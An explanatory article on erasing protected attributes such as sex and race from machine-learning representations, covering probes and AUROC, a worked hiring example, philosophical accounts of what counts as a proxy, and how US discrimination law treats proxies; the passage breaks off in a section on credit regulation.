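# Removing Protected Attributes from Representations When They Are Entangled with Legitimate Features

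## What it means to remove a protected attribute from a representation

Computer systems that rank job applicants, price insurance or screen X-rays usually convert each document or image into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and base every later calculation on that list. Researchers call the list a representation, or an embedding. Representations usually carry information about protected attributes, which are traits such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts decisions, even when nobody recorded the trait. Concept erasure means trying to edit the numbers to remove this information while keeping everything else.

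Removing a protected attribute while keeping everything else is hard because the other information is often entangled, or statistically associated, with the attribute. Qualifications, symptoms and incomes differ on average between groups, so a representation that keeps them also keeps some information about the group.

The reason to try anyway is that a model's output cannot contain more information about an attribute than its input does, so a model whose input contains none cannot be using the attribute. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the standard erasure methods, starts from this point. The converse does not hold, because a model can have the information available and not use it, and a good deal of confusion about erasure comes from forgetting this.

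### Representations and probes

In this section, X is the representation, Z is the protected attribute and W is the task label, the legitimate outcome or qualification that X is supposed to predict. An embedding model generally places similar items near one another. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses surname embeddings in which names with similar spelling or linguistic origin lie close together. A rare surname ending in "dez" therefore tends to lie among other Hispanic surnames, although nobody has labelled it.

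To find out whether X reveals Z, researchers fit a probe, a classifier that learns to predict Z from X. They freeze the original model, collect representations of people whose Z they know, fit the probe on some of those people and test it on the others. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) used this method to test for sex in the representations of five brain-scan models, none of which was trained to predict sex. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on men and women, where guessing scores 0.5) ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across combinations of model and dataset.

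The most common score for a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). If a probe predicts whether someone is a man or a woman, its AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being a man than it gives a randomly chosen woman, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not rise merely because one group is larger.

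A linear probe, usually logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in X. A nonlinear probe can combine the numbers with one another first, so it can detect patterns that a linear probe misses. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a typical pair, logistic regression and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its MLP has two hidden layers of 256 units.

A nonlinear probe can sometimes recover an attribute that no linear probe can detect. Suppose X has just two coordinates, each equally often +1 and −1 among both men and women, and the two signs agree for every man and disagree for every woman. Both coordinates then average zero in both groups. Any weighted sum of them also averages zero in both groups and has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet a probe that multiplies the coordinates identifies everyone's sex without error, since the product is +1 for men and −1 for women.

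Real embeddings show milder versions of this. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear and MLP probes to the embeddings of six chest X-ray models. The linear probe recovered sex from MedCLIP's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.59, and the MLP with 0.94. For race in Biovil, the figures were 0.45 and 0.70. An auditor who used only logistic regression would have thought both embeddings nearly free of the attribute tested. For MedImageInsight, by contrast, the linear probe already reached 0.98 on sex, and the MLP did no better. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear grouping by sex, race or age, so such plots cannot replace probes. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) points out that a low probe score does not guarantee that a stronger adversary will also fail.

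### Why deleting the column fails

Computer scientists have long known that leaving Z out of the data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, is unreliable. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the standard example, in which an algorithm that never receives a person's gender infers it from their name. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a combination of features, such as someone's browsing history, can reveal the attribute even when no single feature does. The usual example for race is the zip code, which often stands in for race because American housing is segregated, as the law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* explains. Some of these proxies are also relevant to the outcome the model predicts.

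The redundancy is dependable enough that fair-lending enforcement in the United States has relied on it. When lenders have no record of race, the standard method infers it from surname and home location. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) report in *STRATA* that a newer model of this type, developed by the company they work for, assigned 88.8% of 981,288 voters to the correct one of five racial groups. Answering "white" every time would have been right about 65% of the time, because that is the share of white people in their voter data. Names are also a less consistent signal than the 88.8% figure suggests. Chasalow and colleagues note that "Lee" looks like an Asian surname, but most Florida voters with that name are white or Black.

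*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018, Reuters) describes the best-known failure in hiring, an experimental tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers neutralised those terms but had no guarantee that the models would not disadvantage women in other ways. The tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which are unlikely to appear on a list of gendered words. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

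In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how well gender could be recovered from 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, with the gender field left out. They used a commercial embedding model to convert each applicant's résumé, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters into about 1,000 numbers, from which a linear probe recovered self-reported gender with an AUROC of 0.996. When they had language models obscure gender cues in the documents, including names, pronouns, titles and words like "daughter" or "waitress", the AUROC fell only to 0.813. It fell to 0.617 when they discarded the text embeddings and described each applicant by 396 criteria that admissions staff consider relevant. Some of the remaining signal may only reflect differences between men and women on those criteria.

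Deleting a protected attribute from the vector is also difficult. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) looked for a "gender unit" in the language model BERT and found that gender information was spread over several dimensions. Sourget and colleagues found that the differences between the average embeddings of demographic groups were scattered across many coordinates. Erasure methods therefore transform the whole vector instead of removing a single coordinate.

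Deleting the protected attribute also does poorly in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested deletion on four policy problems. It narrowed the disparities somewhat in two education settings but did not close them, changed nothing in a housing safety model, and made a model for inmates' mental health slightly less fair.

### A running example

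Imagine 1,000 applicants for a job, half men and half women. The job requires a qualification that 60% of the men and 30% of the women hold.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Women | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The cleanest representation an employer could ask for is a single number that is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for anyone else. It contains no name, college or postcode, but it still reveals something about sex, because two-thirds of the people with a 1 are men and nearly two-thirds of the people with a 0 are women. For a random man and a random woman, the chance that he is qualified and she is not is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the chance that they tie is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. AUROC counts each tie as half, so a probe that predicts "man" from a 1 has an AUROC of 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65.

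In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical models. A representation can contain only features relevant to the task and still reveal the group, because symptoms or disease rates differ between groups.

Suppose the employer's representation also contains names, so that a probe's AUROC is close to 1. An eraser, meaning any function that edits representations to remove information about Z, could in principle remove whatever the names contribute and lower the AUROC to 0.65. The conditional leakage would then be zero, meaning that X would reveal nothing about sex beyond what the qualification itself reveals. To lower the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.5, the eraser would also have to remove some of the information about who is qualified. Perfect erasure and perfect preservation are therefore incompatible when the content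 worth keeping is entangled with the attribute, a limit that Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) concede for their own method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

### Four questions that people often merge

Suppose the employer hires every qualified applicant and no one else. A probe can recover sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.65. The hiring rule uses the qualification and does not otherwise use sex. Relying on the qualification seems justified because the job needs it. The employer still hires 60% of the men but only 30% of the women. An auditor who knew only the probe's score could not tell how the rule uses sex, whether relying on the qualification is justified, or how much outcomes differ.

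Showing that a decision uses the attribute requires evidence about the decision itself. Sourget and colleagues note that their probes do not show that any diagnosis relied on sex or race. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes a similar distinction for insurers, and warns that removing a whole embedding and measuring how the predictions change does not isolate the effect of one protected attribute, since the embedding also encodes other information. A better test is to alter only the signals of the attribute. Isley and colleagues produced male and female versions of each application and compared the predicted admission scores, on a scale of 4 to 20. A model trained on the admissions office's real scores rated the male version 0.64 points lower on average (±0.56), so it did use gender, to men's disadvantage.

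The office's own scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers adjusted for the 396 criteria. They think the text embeddings failed to capture some relevant qualities that correlate with gender, and that gender cues substituted for them. They suggest that the same mechanism, rather than prejudice in past hiring, could explain the behaviour of Amazon's tool. The swap test could detect the use of gender cues, but deciding whether that use was justified required a view about which criteria properly matter. That is an ethical and legal judgement, and it depends partly on when a feature counts as a proxy for a protected attribute, which theorists disagree about.

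The law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment, which British and EU lawyers call direct discrimination, is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A disparate treatment claim against the employer in the example is unlikely to succeed if the rule really is what it appears to be. But hiring women at half the rate of men could lead to a disparate impact claim, and the outcome would depend on how much the job needs the qualification.

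Differences in outcome do not track what a probe can recover. Parikh and colleagues argue that recoverability by itself explains neither unfairness nor gaps in performance. They also show that if X is fully independent of Z, so that no predictor can learn anything about Z from X, any rule that uses only X must select men and women at the same rate, whatever their qualifications. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found a partial link in chest X-ray models. Linearly erasing sex, race and age narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the models called sick patients healthy, but it did not improve privacy. An attacker could tell whose records had been in the training data just as easily as before, and how strongly a patient's embedding encoded demographics had almost no relation to that patient's exposure to the attack.

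### The order of work

Anyone planning an erasure has to choose the standard before the eraser, because the standard determines what counts as success. In the example, an employer who wants X to reveal nothing about sex beyond what the qualification reveals is aiming for an AUROC of 0.65, while one who wants X to be fully independent of sex is aiming for 0.5. Linear methods such as LEACE come with a proof of erasure, but Simai and colleagues stress that it covers only linear probes and that a nonlinear probe can often still recover the attribute.

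The next step is to test the edited representation with newly fitted probes of both kinds, on people whose data were not used to fit the eraser. It is also necessary to measure how much worse the edited representation predicts W, and for whom. Even if the probe results are good and the loss in accuracy is tolerable, the hiring decisions may not have changed, so the old and new decisions need to be compared person by person and group by group. When several models share one representation, information that one model may lawfully use can reach another that may not. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* therefore recommends keeping a record, for each use, of what can be inferred from the embedding and which restrictions apply.

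The remaining check is whether the procedure itself is legal. Fitting and testing an eraser normally requires data on the sex or race of many people, the same data that deletion was meant to keep out of the system. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that American law does not forbid all awareness of race, and that legality depends on when and how the designer takes race into account. It is worth asking a lawyer before fitting anything, because an unfavourable answer would undo all the earlier work.

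## When a feature counts as a proxy

The employer in the example should aim for an AUROC of 0.65 if the qualification is a legitimate feature, or 0.5 if it is a proxy for sex. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that the definition of a racial proxy is "far from obvious" and that every proposed remedy assumes a particular relationship between race and its proxies.

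The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman sorts existing definitions of a proxy into three families, based on statistics, history and the decision-maker's intentions. She also acknowledges in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) that a feature might be part of the protected attribute itself, in which case "proxy" may be the wrong word for it.

### Prediction by way of the attribute

Under the loosest statistical definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with Z. Most features do, at least slightly, so *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) uses a stricter definition. A neutral practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if the link with the group is part of what makes the practice useful.

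Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have these cancers in the family, and that is presumably why membership predicts claims. To check, an analyst would add each applicant's genetic predisposition to the model. If membership then stopped predicting claims, it had been a proxy for genetic information. Adding race instead would probably leave the predictive power of membership unchanged, so membership is not a proxy for race, even if Black customers end up paying more. (This assumes that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy.)

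Nobody has to intend this, and the insurer may have trained the model only to minimise claims. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model will inevitably find proxies when the forbidden trait is "directly predictive", meaning it carries information about the target that no permitted data can supply. The risk is much lower when the trait predicts the target only because it correlates with something measurable.

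In the running example, sex is one of the less risky traits. Suppose 80% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified people would do the job well, whatever their sex. Then 64% of the men and 52% of the women would do well. A model without data on the qualification becomes more accurate by inferring sex from first names. The names are proxies because they don't predict performance among men alone or women alone. They add nothing once the model has the qualification data, so measuring the qualification properly may do more good than erasing names. This fits what Isley and colleagues suspected about their admissions model.

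Hellman replies with a case of unintentional redlining. A bank's algorithm has no data on race, but it predicts repayment from zip codes and so rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Many people would call zip code a proxy for race here. But zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race.

The objection depends on Hellman's strict reading of the definition, in which a feature's correlation with Z must be the only source of its predictive power. Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". Under that looser wording, a zip code might well count as a proxy if it lost some of its predictive power once the bank controlled for race. But many ordinary variables would also lose some, and the definition does not specify how large the loss must be for a variable to count.

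### History and intention

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy for a group when acts of discrimination against that group caused it, directly or indirectly, to pick out the people it does. On this account, zip codes are proxies in the redlining case because discrimination helped determine who lives where. A proxy need not correlate with the group today, and Johnson calls the usual focus on correlation "a red herring".

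The Facebook group is a counterexample because, as Hellman points out, people with a hereditary disease would probably seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. She also objects to Johnson's method of treating the feeling that a case is morally dubious as evidence that the feature has a meaningful connection to the protected group. The feeling may instead reflect a judgement about how the law ought to treat the feature.

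On the historical account, anyone building an eraser may need evidence from outside the data to choose the right target. Suppose the only college that awards the qualification refused women until a few years ago. Now suppose instead that it always welcomed them, and that fewer women applied for reasons unconnected with discrimination. The table of 1,000 applicants and every representation could be the same in both cases, so an eraser fitted to the data would do the same thing in both, even though the right target differs.

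The intentional account starts from deliberate redlining. After American laws barred banks and insurers from considering race, many banks and insurers refused to serve mostly African American districts, often choosing those districts because of who lived there. On this account, a feature is a proxy only when someone uses it in order to select for or against people with Z. The Supreme Court takes roughly this approach under the Constitution, most clearly in *Feeney* (1979). The account is attractive because it identifies a wrongdoer and does not count accidental correlations as proxies.

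The account also excludes almost all of machine learning. Hellman notes that neither the insurer nor the bank that had never seen anyone's race would be using a proxy, because nobody told their models to find one. The account applies equally to well-meant policies. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students, is selecting for race on purpose. Culver (2025), in *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, makes this kind of complaint about schools and public bodies that turned to zip code and income after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions.

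### When the feature is part of the attribute

So far we have treated the feature and the attribute as separate, but for race that is open to question. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that saying race caused someone's worse treatment requires separating race from that person's other attributes, but race is bound up with many social facts that are hard to separate from it.

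The philosopher Lily Hu holds that some of the correlations a model finds with "Black" are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. If so, a model that relies on them is using race itself, not a stand-in for it. The point is easier to see with disability. If an employer rejects wheelchair users, it would be strange to defend the decision by saying that wheelchair use merely correlates with disability. British and EU lawyers have a related idea of inherently discriminatory criteria, and Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues propose tests for them in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024).

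The limits of this account are hard to set. If low income is part of what race is, a bank that lends according to income is lending according to race, and an eraser that removed race would have to remove income too. Hellman thinks it often makes no practical difference whether a feature is a proxy for a trait or part of it, since the law should treat a rule against wheelchair users as a rule against disabled people in either case. She accepts that some disputes about the boundaries of a trait would remain.

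### What the label is for

Each of these definitions matches a way people use the word "proxy", and Hellman argues that exchanging examples will never settle which is correct. She suggests asking what the label is for. In discrimination law, calling a feature a proxy means that a decision based on it should have to meet the same standard of justification as a decision based on Z. Some decisions would meet that standard, so using a proxy is not always wrong.

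She compares proxies in discrimination to proxies in voting. A club member who cannot attend a meeting may name someone to vote in their place, and correlation between the two people is irrelevant. If the club's president chose the stand-in instead, that person might count as a proxy under the rules, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of letting members vote. What counts as a proxy depends on the practice and its purpose, and people disagree about both in the case of discrimination.

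Theorists disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black, and hires Jane instead. If discrimination depends on the reasons people act on, Jack has not discriminated by race, and only the intentional account of proxies can be right. If it depends on what caused the decision, he has, and the statistical, historical and intentional accounts all remain possible. Choosing among them requires explaining why the law protects the trait.

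Hellman favors a causal account, and thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On her view, a feature is a proxy if it is causally linked to the trait and excluding people by it expresses much the same thing as excluding them by the trait itself. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly uses a proxy for sex, whether or not anyone intended it. A preference for students whose parents did not attend college does not use a proxy for race, even when the university's purpose is racial diversity. She finds zip code a closer case, but plausibly a proxy because its history in lending is so well known.

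These verdicts are sensible, but they are easier to reach for a well-known college like Wellesley than for an embedding. The 417th number in a vector has no public meaning, so an auditor would have to trace its effect back to something in the résumé before asking what that effect expresses. It is also unclear whether the law should treat proxies the same way as Z. *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen) argues that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong in a third category, outside both direct and indirect discrimination.

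### Two numerical tests

Some lawyers would rather measure proxies than define them. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposed in 2026 that American civil rights law adopt a ceiling on mutual information, a measure from information theory of how much one variable reveals about another. For a decision D and a protected attribute Z, the formula is

I(Z; D) = Σ p(z, d) · log₂[ p(z, d) / (p(z) · p(d)) ]

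where the sum runs over every combination of group and decision. The ratio compares how common each combination is with how common it would be if the decision were independent of the group. The result is in bits. When the groups are of equal size, as in the example, 0 means that the decision reveals nothing about the group and 1 means that it reveals the group completely.

Swisher imagines a hiring tool that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives about 0.278 bits of mutual information between race and recommendation. If the law set the ceiling at 0.1 bits, the tool would presumptively be discriminating by proxy. Whoever deployed it would then have to show that it served a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design was available. Plaintiffs would not have to identify which of a hundred input features was responsible, which is an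 advantage over existing law.

In the running example, hiring exactly the qualified applicants gives

0.30 · log₂(0.30/0.225) + 0.20 · log₂(0.20/0.275) + 0.15 · log₂(0.15/0.225) + 0.35 · log₂(0.35/0.275) ≈ 0.067 bits.

The employer would pass under the proposal but fail the four-fifths rule, the federal guideline Swisher uses for comparison. Women are hired at half the rate of men, and the guideline treats any rate below 80% of men's as evidence of disparate impact.

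The ceiling has a worse problem when an employer hires few people. Suppose the employer hired 25 of the 500 men and none of the women. Most applicants of both sexes would be rejected, so the decision would carry only about 0.025 bits of information about sex. A rule that excluded every woman would pass by a wide margin. A workable ceiling would have to take the hiring rate into account.

The formula also leaves out W. If 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants held a qualification that the job really needed, hiring exactly the qualified applicants would produce the same 0.278 bits as the tool in the example. The employer would have a chance to justify the result, but no one could distinguish the two cases from the number alone.

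Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, prefers to compare models. Among those that achieve a lawful goal equally well, the decision-maker should use the one with the weakest "total proxy power", meaning the one where Z indirectly explains the least. In one of his examples, a hiring model that considers applicants' undergraduate major picks 60 men and 40 women. Without the major, it picks 50 of each for the same projected profit, so the employer must drop the major.

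This rule is appealing, but proxy power is hard to measure. Fagan suggests combining each variable's correlation with Z and its importance to the prediction, then adding up the results, though he warns that this can produce errors. His alternative is to add Z to the model and see how much it raises R-squared, the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains. If R-squared goes from 65% to 70%, he puts the proxy power at 5%, which he also suggests as a possible cap.

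The alternative seems to measure the wrong thing. The rise in R-squared measures what Z adds to the other variables, and Z would add nothing to a perfect set of proxies. In Fagan's own opening example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which together explain all the variation, but only because they reveal who is divorced. Adding marital status could not raise R-squared above 100%, so the bank's model would score zero.

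### What the employer should erase

The employer should act quite differently depending on which account or test it uses. In the table, X contains names as well as the qualification, and the qualification predicts performance equally well for men and women.

| Standard | Is the qualification a proxy for sex? | What to erase from X |
|---|---|---|
| Any correlation with sex | Yes | All dependence on sex (AUROC of 0.5) |
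| Predictive power that comes from sex | No | Only what X reveals about sex beyond the qualification (AUROC of 0.65) |
| A history of discrimination | If discrimination explains why fewer women hold it | Whatever dependence has that history, perhaps all of it |
| Intention | If the employer chose it to keep women out | Nothing, without such a purpose |
| Part of the attribute | If holding it less often is part of what being a woman socially consists in | Every feature that makes up the attribute |
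| Ceiling of 0.1 bits | No, at 0.067 bits | Enough to keep each decision under the ceiling |
| Weakest proxy power | If another feature predicts as well and is less tied to sex | Whatever can go without loss of accuracy |

The second row is the most natural reading of "remove sex but keep the qualifications", and is the aim of conditional erasure. It assumes that the qualification is legitimate. An employer who had added an unnecessary degree requirement could use the degree as W and erase everything else, and the erasure would look just as successful.

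An employer is more exposed to a claim of intentional discrimination than it may appear, because once a probe has shown that a feature reveals sex, the employer can no longer say it did not know. Fagan argues that continuing to use a near-perfect substitute for a protected trait when other variables would work makes deliberate discrimination more plausible, although constitutional law requires more than knowledge.

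### Classification and disadvantage

An older disagreement about what is wrong with discrimination underlies much of this. One view, which American lawyers call anticlassification, is that decision-makers should not sort people by race or sex. The other, antisubordination, is that they should not keep disadvantaged groups down, whatever criteria they use.

Huq (2024) argues that anticlassification rules now dominate American equal protection law, but disputes the Supreme Court's view that they are simple to apply. A court cannot say whether a rule classifies by race without some theory of what belongs in the category, and Hu raises the same problem about algorithms. Someone who holds the anticlassification view would probably accept an AUROC of 0.65, since the employer is then sorting people by qualification, but might object to the eraser because fitting it requires sorting people by sex.

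For those who care about group disadvantage, an employer that hires 60% of the men and 30% of the women needs to justify the gap, even if the model was never given names. That does not mean every such gap is wrong. Cossette-Lefebvre, in *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?*, considers both structural disadvantage and whether the decision-maker was negligent. On that approach, it would matter whether the employer had checked that the job needs the qualification. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, would treat discrimination as a matter of fair procedure and the share of each group hired as a separate matter of distributive justice.

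Concern for disadvantaged groups is not necessarily a reason to erase more. Full independence from sex would equalise hiring rates, but it would not give the qualification to the women who lack it. Paying for their training might help them more, and the employer would need to keep its records of sex to see whether the training worked.

A law's purpose can sometimes determine whether a feature counts as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a law bars the use of a trait that predicts the outcome, its main aim is to prevent bad outcomes for people with that trait. American law forbids health insurers to discriminate on genetic information, partly to spread the cost of illness. A health insurer therefore has good reason to erase everything that reveals genetic risk, even if its predictions get worse, because the law is meant to make it give up that accuracy. An employer has no similar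 duty to ignore who can do the job.

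## How United States law treats proxies

American courts seldom define a proxy. In a disparate treatment case, they ask why an employer, lender or public body used a criterion. Some statutes also allow disparate impact claims, in which courts ask whether the criterion disadvantaged a protected group without good reason. A criterion can pass one test and fail the other. Since 2025, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact wherever it can.

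### Purpose and knowledge

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a written test of verbal skills that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal failure rates do not by themselves violate the Constitution. The applicants had to prove a discriminatory purpose, although the Court accepted the unequal effects as part of the evidence.

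Under *Feeney* (1979), a policy has a discriminatory purpose only if lawmakers chose it at least partly "because of" the harm it does to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. Massachusetts ranked veterans ahead of everyone else for many civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the law even though the legislature obviously knew who would benefit.

Veterans made up over a quarter of the state's population, so roughly half of the men and 1% of the women could claim the preference. A probe given only veteran status would have had an AUROC of about 0.74 for sex, higher than the 0.65 for the job qualification in the running example.

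An erased representation fails this test if anyone chose the features, the task label or the eraser to favour one sex. An employer that keeps the qualification because the job needs it passes, even if a probe can still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.65. It would fail if it had picked an irrelevant requirement to keep women out, however little a probe could recover about sex.

The Constitution binds public bodies, while Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers private employers too. Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, even without hostility. In *Manhart* (1978), the Los Angeles water and power department made women pay about 15% more than men towards their pensions because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true and the department meant no harm, but the Court held that it was treating individual women worse because of their sex.

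A hiring model would be in much the same position if it had a column for sex and marked women down because this improved its predictions. If the model inferred sex from first names instead, its calculations would barely change, but the legal case would be harder because the plaintiff would have to persuade a court that using the names amounts to using sex. The employer could reply that nobody decided to use them that way.

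### Criteria close enough to count as the trait

Courts sometimes treat a neutral criterion as if it were a protected trait. Hawaii once let only descendants of the people who lived in the islands in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court called ancestry a proxy for race and struck the restriction down.

In *Bray* (1993), the Supreme Court said it would presume an intention to target a group if there is no rational reason to single out the activity in question and the people who engage in it belong exclusively or predominantly to that group. Its example was that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews. The Court refused to presume hostility to women from opposition to abortion, because people have other reasons for opposing it. Similarly, the presumption would not apply to a job qualification, because employers have an obvious motive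 for wanting one.

Federal appeals courts often speak of the "fit" between a criterion and a trait. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), the Seventh Circuit described an employer who rejects people with grey hair. A few young people have grey hair, but the fit with age is close enough that the employer is discriminating by age. In *Pacific Shores* (2013), a case about a city's restrictions on group homes for recovering addicts, the Ninth Circuit similarly said that a rule can amount to open discrimination when its criteria are closely enough associated with the disfavoured group.

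Basing a decision on a factor that correlates with a protected attribute is not, by itself, intentional discrimination. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension was due to vest. Vesting depended on years of service, which rise with age. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", because an employer can take account of one while ignoring the other. It left open the case of an employer that uses pension status as a stand-in for age.

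The rulings about fit come closest to what a probe measures, since fit is partly statistical. But courts look at the criterion that drove the challenged decision, and a hiring model may never use the combination of numbers that a probe finds.

The AUROC is also a poor measure of fit. Suppose that 10 of the 500 women in the running example attended a women's college, and the employer marks them down for it. Everyone marked down for this reason is a woman, and a court would readily recognise sex discrimination. But a probe that used only college attendance would have an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, so an auditor who accepted that score as a pass would miss the discrimination.

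### The Justice Department's guidance

Since July 2025 the Justice Department has applied the idea of a proxy mainly to diversity programmes. Under its guidance, an organisation that receives federal money relies on an unlawful proxy if it "intentionally uses ostensibly neutral criteria" as substitutes for race, sex or another protected trait, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *Attorney General Issues New Guidance to Federal Agencies* (2025). The criteria are a problem if the organisation selects them because they correlate with the trait, or uses them intending to help or harm people who have it.

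One example is an employer that requires "cultural competence" to judge candidates by ethnicity. Another is recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition. Crowell & Moring point out that the government had never before called such geographic recruitment unlawful, and that several courts appear to disagree. The guidance, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, describes its examples only as "potentially unlawful", and the Justice Department (2025) presents its recommended practices as non-binding.

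Like the intentional account of proxies, this definition seems to exclude a model that learned a correlation with race during training without anyone noticing, at least until a developer discovers the correlation and keeps the feature for that reason.

The guidance also advises organisations to evaluate whether their criteria are proxies and to document what they find. Fitting a probe is an obvious way to do this, but a plaintiff might later obtain the written record of how well the model's inputs reveal race.

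### Disparate impact in three steps

Disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, where the company operated, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements, whatever the employer intended, unless they are related to the job. Congress wrote the modern version of this rule into the statute in 1991.

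The plaintiff first has to show a disparity. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for this step. In the running example, the women's hiring rate is 0.5 times the men's, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the employer needs a justification even though it selects purely on merit. Courts also consider whether chance could explain a gap, and this one is more than nine standard errors wide.

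To reach 0.8 while hiring all 300 qualified men, the employer would have to hire 240 women, but only 150 are qualified. To reach it by hiring only qualified people, the employer would have to turn away 113 of the qualified men. The rule does not require either choice, and falling below 0.8 only moves the case to the next step.

Under Title VII, a plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the gap in outcomes. But if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Someone challenging a model built on embeddings, each a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, therefore has a reasonable argument that they don't have to identify which coordinate caused the gap.

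The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In the example, 80% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified people would do the job well, which is good evidence that the qualification is job-related. If the representation also contains names, an eraser that removes what the names add would help the employer argue that the qualification alone produces the gap, but it would not help prove that the job needs the qualification.

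Even a justified practice is unlawful if the plaintiff identifies an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. Equal hiring rates are probably not such an alternative here. To hire 450 people at equal rates, the employer would have to replace 75 qualified men with 75 unqualified women, and about 30 fewer of the 450 would do the job well. Erasing the names is a better candidate because it would not reduce accuracy. The legal questions about an erased representation are therefore how large a gap its decisions leave, whether the job justifies that gap, and whether another version would do as well with a smaller gap.

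Age discrimination law is more favorable to employers. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims about age in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer is not liable if the disparity comes from a reasonable factor other than age.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how these rules apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected for all of them. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a probe would very likely have recovered his race from it. In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California nevertheless dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. It allowed the disparate impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged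 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

### Credit after July 2026

Lenders now face a different federal rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids them to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other traits. From 1977 its main regulation included an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. Under this test, a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral practice hurt a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well.

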